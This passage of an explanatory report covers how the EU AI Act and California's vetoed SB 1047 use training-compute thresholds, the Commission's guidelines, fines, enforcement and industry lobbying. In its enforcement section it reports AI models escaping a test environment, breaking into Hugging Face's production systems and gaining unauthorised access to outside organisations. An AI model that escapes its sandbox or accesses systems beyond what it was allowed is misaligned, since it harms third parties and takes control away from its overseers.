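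The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the criterion, which for this company is mainly its compute estimate. The company believes that its model will lag well behind the leading ones, so it tries to rebut the classification. Article 52 allows it to argue that, "exceptionally" and because of the model's specific characteristics, the model does not present systemic risks.

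The company has to submit these arguments with the notification, before it has a finished model to test. It can offer results from smaller trial models, a description of the training data and a forecast of benchmark scores. If the Commission considers the forecast too uncertain and rejects the arguments, the model counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, because the company bears the burden of proof.

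Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the company's duties while it waits. The company can challenge a rejection in the EU courts, but the article's procedure for reassessment after six months expressly covers only models the Commission has designated. The Commission also adds the model to a public list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

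### What the provider then has to do

Like every provider of a general-purpose model, the company must draw up technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU has the same duties if it places its model on the EU market, and must generally appoint a representative there.

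Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

| Duty | What it could involve for this company |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests | Testers try to get the model to help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level | The company finds that the model can exploit software flaws, so it trains the model to refuse such requests and limits who can use it |
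| Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | After release, the company tells the AI Office about an attack in which the model played a part and what it has done in response |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | The company restricts access to the weights and secures its data centre |

The December draft also made energy reporting a separate duty for systemic-risk models. In the final law, energy use is part of the technical documentation for general-purpose models.

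The company can show compliance by following an approved code of practice. Once a European harmonised standard is available, a company that follows it would be presumed to meet the duties it covers. If the company uses neither, Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for assessment by the Commission. The draft had required the Commission to approve these means, so the final wording is easier on companies that choose their own methods.

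The Act lets a company release its model without a licence from the European Commission, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access for evaluations, require safety measures or order the model's withdrawal.

### Fines

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 per cent of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

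The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds are breaking the Act's substantive rules, giving false or incomplete information, refusing access to a model and ignoring an order to reduce a risk. These grounds matter for a compute threshold because the Commission relies heavily on providers' own calculations. A company that negligently understated its training compute could be fined both for giving false information and for failing to notify the Commission.

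Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the provider and hear the provider's response. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The single market as a legal basis

The European Union can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they do not mention AI. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws so that the single market can work. It also rests on Article 16, on data protection, which supports certain rules on biometric systems and has little to do with the compute threshold.

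The case for using Article 114 is that 27 different sets of AI rules would obstruct trade. A provider would have to prepare separate tests and paperwork for each country, and some countries might block its model. This happened on a small scale in spring 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT from operating there while it remained available in most of the Union. Article 114 also requires the Commission to aim for a high level of health, safety, environmental and consumer protection in its proposals, so a law about the market can contain serious safety duties.

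Article 114 does not give the Union a general power to regulate, however. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because much of the ban did not remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. A provider could similarly argue that biological weapons and loss of control over AI are security problems with little connection to the market. This argument seems weak, since providers sell the same models throughout the Union and differing national safety rules would directly affect those sales. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

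Parliament and the Council made the AI Act a regulation, which under Article 288 of the same treaty is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. A directive would have set a goal and left each member state to pass its own statute to reach it. Because the Act is a regulation, providers in France and Poland came under the same duties on 2 August 2025 without a vote in either national parliament. National courts must apply the Act even where a national statute conflicts with it.

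Only the Commission can supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. France, Germany and Italy therefore cannot use lenient national enforcement to soften the duties they opposed in 2023. Member states still had to appoint authorities and set penalties for other parts of the Act, such as the rules on high-risk systems.

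## Applying and revising the European threshold, 2025–2026

The AI Act sets a compute figure for systemic risk but none for deciding which smaller models are general-purpose. It gives only a few examples of the computation to count and does not settle who is responsible when one company alters another's model. The European Commission filled these gaps in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued on 18 July 2025, two weeks before providers' duties began. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, so a provider may dispute the guidelines, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

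### A second, lower threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, such as adopting a copyright policy. The Act defines these models by the range of tasks they can perform, which a small developer may find hard to judge. The Commission therefore introduced a simpler test. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

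The figure comes from a passage in the Act's preamble that treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission calculated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size and got values between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. A model with more parameters can take less compute to train if its developer uses less data. One of the eight has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, while another with 600 million parameters exceeds it because it was trained on 36 trillion.

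The Commission's consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22 floating-point operations, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it tenfold after concluding that several of its original example models were unrepresentative because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. Small companies can still afford to train a model at the higher threshold, since a training run of that size costs roughly $100,000.

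The test is indicative, so it can misclassify models in either direction. A model that only transcribes speech, only plays chess or only forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 operations. An unusually versatile model can qualify with fewer than 10^23.

### Counting compute over a model's life

The Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle, and anything the same provider does to the model afterwards as further development of the same model. A model's total compute can therefore cross the threshold of 10^25 operations long after the first run. Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and later spends another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. For this reason,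 the Commission expects providers whose models are below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute, including after release. A provider could object that the Act's preamble mentions only work done "prior to deployment".

Providers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A provider that merges the weights of several models must include the compute used to produce those weights. Providers must count every operation equally, whatever number format the chips use. They may leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and calculations that chips repeat only to save memory. The notification must state the total to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it.

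The Commission also explained how it would judge a provider's attempt to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The provider needs evidence "manifestly calling into question" whether its model is among the most advanced, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds 10^25. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission regards them as managing a systemic risk that still exists. But the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so a provider has a better case if its model lags behind them.

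If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If it accepts them, the provider is free of the extra duties but must notify again when the relevant facts change substantially.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

Many companies adapt existing models, and making each of them repeat the original developer's paperwork would achieve little. The Commission therefore treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

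Take the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. A third of that is 1.2 × 10^25. A legal software company now trains the model further on 100 billion tokens of court judgments:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^11) = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This is less than 1 per cent of the original compute and a fiftieth of the amount that would make the company a provider. To reach that amount, a third of the original compute, the company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would take about 28 days on 10,000 H100 chips. It would then have to notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. If the original model did not pose systemic risk, the company would have to document only its own changes and the new data.

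Some developers do not publish their training compute. If the legal software company could neither find nor estimate the figure, its threshold would instead be a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24), which it would reach after training on 1.4 trillion tokens. Customers can therefore come under the Act's duties much sooner when a developer does not disclose its compute.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 operations. But the second company has added only 22 per cent of the original compute, so it does not normally count as the model's provider. If the original developer had done the same extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the model or find that the modification had changed it significantly.

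A modification can matter a great deal but use little compute. Removing a model's safety training, for example, may take a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training run. The guidelines leave room to treat such a change as significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But the European Commission omits that qualification in its *General FAQ*, where it writes that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third. A company that relied on the FAQ would have a reasonable complaint if the AI Office later took the broader view. The Commission expected few modifications to reach a third in 2025 but thought the number might grow.

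### A voluntary code for binding duties

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. Independent experts drafted a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to supply this detail, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for providers of systemic-risk models. Article 55 of the Act, for example, requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. A provider sends its first report within two days if its model has contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

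Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties apply to providers whether or not they sign. The AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, assessed the Code as adequate, so a provider can follow it to demonstrate compliance. Following the Code carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, which creates a presumption of conformity, and the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the Act.

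Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code by early August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under the guidelines, a provider that opts out of a chapter cannot use the Code to show that it meets the duties covered by that chapter, so xAI had to show in some other way that it met the rules on transparency and copyright.

The marketing news site PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

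A company that does not sign the Code must tell the AI Office which measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code, so even a company that rejects the Code may use it as a checklist. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they keep their commitments.

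The Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. This gave them little protection from fines, since the Commission could not fine any provider of a general-purpose model before 2 August 2026. Providers benefit more from the extended deadline for older models, which gives those on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because the guidelines treat a provider's updates as part of the same model, a company can apparently keep improving an older model without losing the extended deadline.

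### How many models exceed 10^25

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and 22 more that it thinks fell below that threshold but cannot confidently rule out. The list ends around mid-2025, so the total in late 2026 is almost certainly higher. It includes models from the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia, some of which may never have been available in the EU. The number of models subject to the Act's duties could therefore differ considerably from Epoch AI's count.

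Epoch AI classes only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, usually because the developer disclosed the model's size and training data or its hardware. For many others it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. It labels ten of the estimates speculative. Six models, including Mistral Large, have central estimates between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, so they could be below the threshold if those estimates are modestly too high. Unlike outside researchers, who usually have to estimate compute, the AI Office can ask providers for their own figures.

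The number will probably grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts it at 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

### Changing the threshold

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure by delegated act and add benchmarks or other indicators of capability. The changes must aim to keep the classification in line with the state of the art, for instance after algorithms or hardware improve. Because EU legislators can delegate only non-essential parts of a law, the Commission could not use this power to remove the duties in Article 55. Replacing training compute with a test of company revenue would probably also need new legislation.

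Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. It then sends the act to Parliament and the Council, either of which can veto it during an objection period of three to six months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority. A few large countries therefore have much less power to block a delegated act than they had to block the Act itself. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the Act, but to stop a delegated act they would need a coalition representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. At any time, Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

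The Commission's two other thresholds are much easier to change because they appear only in its guidelines:

| Threshold | Effect | Legal source | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | The model normally counts as general-purpose | Guidelines | The Commission revises the guidelines |
| One third of the original compute | A company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider | Guidelines | The Commission revises the guidelines |
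| 10^25 FLOP | The model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Article 51(2) | A delegated act, subject to veto, or new legislation |

The Act sets no formula for adjusting the threshold, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. The paper reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than tracking a fixed level of ability as algorithms improve.

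By that standard, 10^25 was already too low in mid-2025, when at least 33 models probably exceeded it. But 10^26 might have been too high. Only two models on Epoch AI's list have estimates above it: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Several others have no numerical estimate, so the true number may have been larger. A threshold between the two would have come closer to the target. For example, 12 of the models with numerical estimates were at or above 3 × 10^25.

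### Benchmarks and reach

The study by Erben and colleagues was one of six that the Joint Research Centre commissioned from outside experts to help the Commission classify models. The European Commission (2025) announced the series in October 2025. Two of the other studies propose measures that could work alongside compute.

One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes replacing the guess about a model's ability with a score. Researchers would collect existing models' results on several benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They would then weight each test using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combination of tests that best captures the differences between models, and combine each model's weighted results into a single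 score. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if it scored above a level based on a reference model chosen by the regulator.

This measure would catch an efficient model that matched the leading models with less training, but like any capability test, it can be applied only once a model exists. The benchmarks also no longer distinguish the best models once they all score near the maximum. The study therefore envisages an update every six months, which would be difficult if each update required a delegated act with an objection period of at least three months.

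Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) describe a "reach trigger" based on how widely people use a model. Providers above a set size would report their usage, and the regulator would decide what level of use deserved closer attention. Reach would complement compute and capability tests, since a little-used model can also be dangerous.

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have adopted or formally proposed any change to the 10^25 figure. The longer the threshold stays unchanged, the more models the AI Office will have to supervise, including many no longer near the frontier.

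### Pressure from industry and Washington

The Trump administration opposed the European rules from its first weeks in office. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In April the US Mission to the European Union wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. In early July more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, among them the rules for general-purpose models.

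The Commission rejected any delay. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025. Later that month, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission answered that the EU and its member states had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their own territory.

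The Commission made larger concessions on the rest of the Act. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, and the EU adopted the part on AI in 2026. The amendments delay the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). They also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent.

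The main change for general-purpose models concerns supervision. In April 2026, the European Commission said the package would give the AI Office central oversight of AI systems built on such models. The AI Office already supervised a system when the same company provided both it and the underlying model. The package also extended some simplified procedures, including lighter technical documentation, from small companies to slightly larger ones.

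The Omnibus appears to have left the 10^25 presumption and the Article 55 duties unchanged, and it did not delay the Commission's power to enforce them. Industry therefore won a long postponement for high-risk systems but not for the most powerful models. Part of the reason may be that the Commission can supervise general-purpose models itself, whereas the high-risk rules depend on national authorities, many of which were not ready. Only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market supervision by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites.

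### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission promised in the guidelines to take a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate" approach to using the enforcement powers it gained on 2 August 2026. This usually means asking questions before demanding access to a model.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Leading AI companies can assign far more people to a single model. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models.

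In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv, but Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

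On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. These questions follow directly from the classification that the compute threshold supports. A company with a model above 10^25 FLOP has to explain how it evaluates and secures its models, while a company below the threshold normally answers only for the basic duties.

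Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed this first use of the powers to Euractiv without naming the companies (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 providers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). One set of requests covered the safety of the most advanced models. The other covered copyright and transparency, and was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or not published summaries of their training data.

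The Commission's public statements soon became sharper. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could restrict or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Five days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for "pacing" frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). The Act would be hard to use for that purpose, because it lets the Commission restrict or withdraw models on the EU market but gives it no express power to halt a training run.

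In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

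Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could argue that this exception covers a model under test. The argument is weaker if the model is already on sale, because the duty to manage systemic risk then lasts for the model's whole life. It is also weaker if the company relies on the model internally to provide a service to customers, because the guidelines treat this as placing the model on the market.

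The AI Office appears not to have fined a provider or restricted a model by early December 2026. If the companies' answers prove inadequate, the office could next evaluate the models itself.

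## California's vetoed bill of 2024, SB 1047

Just over three months after President Biden signed his executive order, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which used the same compute threshold but would have imposed much heavier duties. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to give the government information, while SB 1047 would also have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. The California Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

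Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, presented the bill as a way to turn the White House commitments of 2023 into law, because companies might abandon voluntary promises under new leadership or competitive pressure. The bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its headquarters to another state.

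### A compute test joined to a cost test

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered two kinds of model:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, if that compute cost more than $100 million
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if that compute cost more than $10 million

Developers would have worked out the cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training. The dollar amounts would have risen with inflation from 2026.

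Wiener had started with the compute figure alone. He added the cost test after start-ups complained that the bill might cover them, and announced it at a public meeting where he said he wanted the bill to be "light touch", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Even if cheaper chips had let a start-up train a model with 10^26 operations for $20 million, the cost test would have exempted the model.

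For newly trained models, the cost test would have mattered more than the compute test. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to reach $100 million. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy about 2.8 × 10^26 operations two years later, so the effective threshold would have risen without any decision by the state. For fine-tuning, the compute test would have mattered more, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, roughly twice the dollar minimum.

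Opponents thought the cost test would create its own problems. In a coalition letter, the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) pointed out that one company might train a model above the threshold and remain regulated, while a competitor that trained a similar model for less money six months later would not be regulated. A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked, in an interview the firm published, whether training costs included salaries, data and earlier training runs. The final bill resolved part of this question by counting only compute at cloud prices, but it did not specify how to treat earlier runs.

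SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update both compute figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency would have considered how much compute had gone into models identified as dangerous, any similar federal thresholds, and advice from industry, academics and open-source developers. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force.

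The agency could not change the dollar amounts, so in practice it could have narrowed the law by raising the main compute figure but could hardly have widened it by lowering the figure. For example, if it had lowered the figure to 10^25 because algorithms had improved, a model that cost $10 million to train would still have been exempt.

### What developers would have had to do

The bill concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and damage on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

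Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer planned to test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and give the state's attorney general the full text on request.

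Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. But the developer would not have needed the state's permission, and Wiener had rejected proposals to require a licence to train large models.

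The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies with clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. Biden had only told the Commerce Department to propose such a requirement, and only for foreign customers.

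The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A large company can face a much higher fine under the EU's AI Act, which bases fines on worldwide turnover. A Californian court could also have awarded damages or issued an injunction.

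### The coalitions and the August amendments

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it, as did Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

Most of the industry opposed the bill. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, wrote an open letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from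 California, objected that the bill dealt with hypothetical risks and neglected existing ones such as discrimination and deepfakes.

Some of the opponents' claims were wrong. Y Combinator argued that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. An early version did require developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but, as Wiener replied, perjury means knowingly lying under oath. Critics also feared that the shutdown duty would effectively ban open-source models, since developers cannot switch off copies that other people hold. Wiener amended the bill to clarify that the duty covered only models the developer controlled.

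Anthropic (2024) offered conditional support in a letter of 23 July. It proposed that the state require companies to publish safety protocols but let each company decide what its protocol contained. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials who enforced detailed standards in advance might enforce the wrong ones. It also asked that the state be allowed to raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

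Wiener adopted many of these proposals on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the main changes. Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. He removed the perjury clause and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. He also made the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning permanent, mainly to reassure open-source developers.

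Wiener kept the duties on cloud companies and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. His amendments still won qualified approval from Anthropic (2024), which told Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that it was not certain. Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed.

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1 (Fortune, 2024). The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

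### Newsom's veto and the sponsors' answers

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate and to the evidence behind it.

Newsom argued that a model's size and cost do not determine its danger. He said smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

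Wiener had already answered a similar objection from Y Combinator in July. He argued that developers had tested the models then available, all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that the evidence suggested these models could not cause critical harm. The threshold therefore exempted models with some evidence of safety and covered larger ones that nobody yet knew enough about. Wiener added that anyone harmed by a smaller model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law.

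This defence was reasonable for the general-purpose models of 2024 but weaker for specialised models, because Wiener's bill had no equivalent of the much lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order. Negligence law is a poor substitute for testing, because a victim can usually claim damages only after the harm. Newsom's objection grew stronger in 2026, when very capable models fell below the American threshold. But this gap is mainly a reason to add rules for smaller models, and the veto left both large and small models without the bill's safeguards.

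Newsom also wanted rules to depend on how a system was used. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

The sponsors answered that rules on use do not stop people who intend to break the law. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the sponsors at Wiener's public meeting, noted that terrorism is already illegal, which does not prevent terrorists from using a powerful model. Punishment comes too late for harms on that scale. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Lofgren, Wiener listed nine other California bills on particular uses and harms, including automated decisions, political advertising and sexual deepfakes. California's legislature usually deals with such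 problems in separate bills, so SB 1047 did not have to cover them all.

The sponsors had the stronger argument. Regulating use works well when a known company uses AI for a known purpose, such as screening job applicants, but badly when someone steals a model's weights or uses an ordinary chatbot to plan an attack. In those cases, only the developer can test the model beforehand. Newsom's complaint about basic functions also overstated the burden, because a developer would have had to test the model for critical harms but not separately justify ordinary uses such as writing emails.

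Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and might not keep pace with the technology. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd" because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He also complained that Newsom had not raised these points while there was still time to amend the bill.

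The support of eminent researchers does not by itself show that 10^26 was the right figure. Wiener had a better answer in the bill, which required developers to consider industry practice and federal guidance as they changed, and let the state revise the compute figures every year. But Newsom was partly right that the bill was inflexible. The agency could not have replaced compute with a test of ability, and the fixed cost minimum would have kept it from extending the rules to cheaper models with dangerous capabilities.

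### The expert group's report of June 2025

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked outside experts for advice on future rules. He chose three people to lead them: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June.

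The group largely agreed with Newsom about thresholds. It thought compute predicts risk poorly because compute does not reflect how a model is released and used. Models for text, images and other media also need very different amounts of compute, so no single threshold suits them all. The group added that developers were shifting compute from training models to running them, and that it was becoming harder to account for synthetic data and for training on another model's outputs. After the public comments, it strengthened its criticism of rules based on compute alone.

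The experts did not find a single replacement for compute. Regulators must decide which evaluations of dangerous abilities to trust before they can rely on them. A model's number of users shows how widely a failure could spread, but developers may not know that number, especially if they have published the weights.

The group therefore recommended matching the measure to the purpose of each duty. A state could, for example, use compute to decide which developers must run safety tests, the test results to decide who needs stronger safeguards, and the number of users to decide who must monitor wider social effects. The group cited the AI Act's additional criteria for systemic risk as a model of flexibility. It also wanted governments to be able to replace a measure, not just change its threshold.

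SB 1047 was closer to this approach than Newsom's veto message suggests. The bill used compute and cost to determine who had to test, but whether it banned a model's release depended on the remaining risk. It departed from the group's advice mainly by providing no way to cover a dangerous model below the threshold or exempt a harmless one above it from the annual audits.

The group gave more support to Wiener on the evidence of danger. It wrote that evidence of risks from biological and other weapons had grown since the veto. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group also argued that lawmakers need not wait for a disaster, since modelling and experience in other industries count as evidence. For example,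 the damage from a nuclear weapon can be predicted without seeing one explode.

The group took no position on any particular bill. But it favoured publishing safety practices, assessment by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of incidents, all of which SB 1047 had contained in some form. Its main principles did not include a ban on risky releases or a duty to be able to shut a model down. Wiener could therefore return with a bill focused on disclosure and cite the governor's own experts in support. KQED reported that he said he had written the bill, SB 53, to align with the group's findings. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September 2025, without the doubts it had expressed about SB 1047 a year earlier.

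## The state laws of California, New York and Illinois

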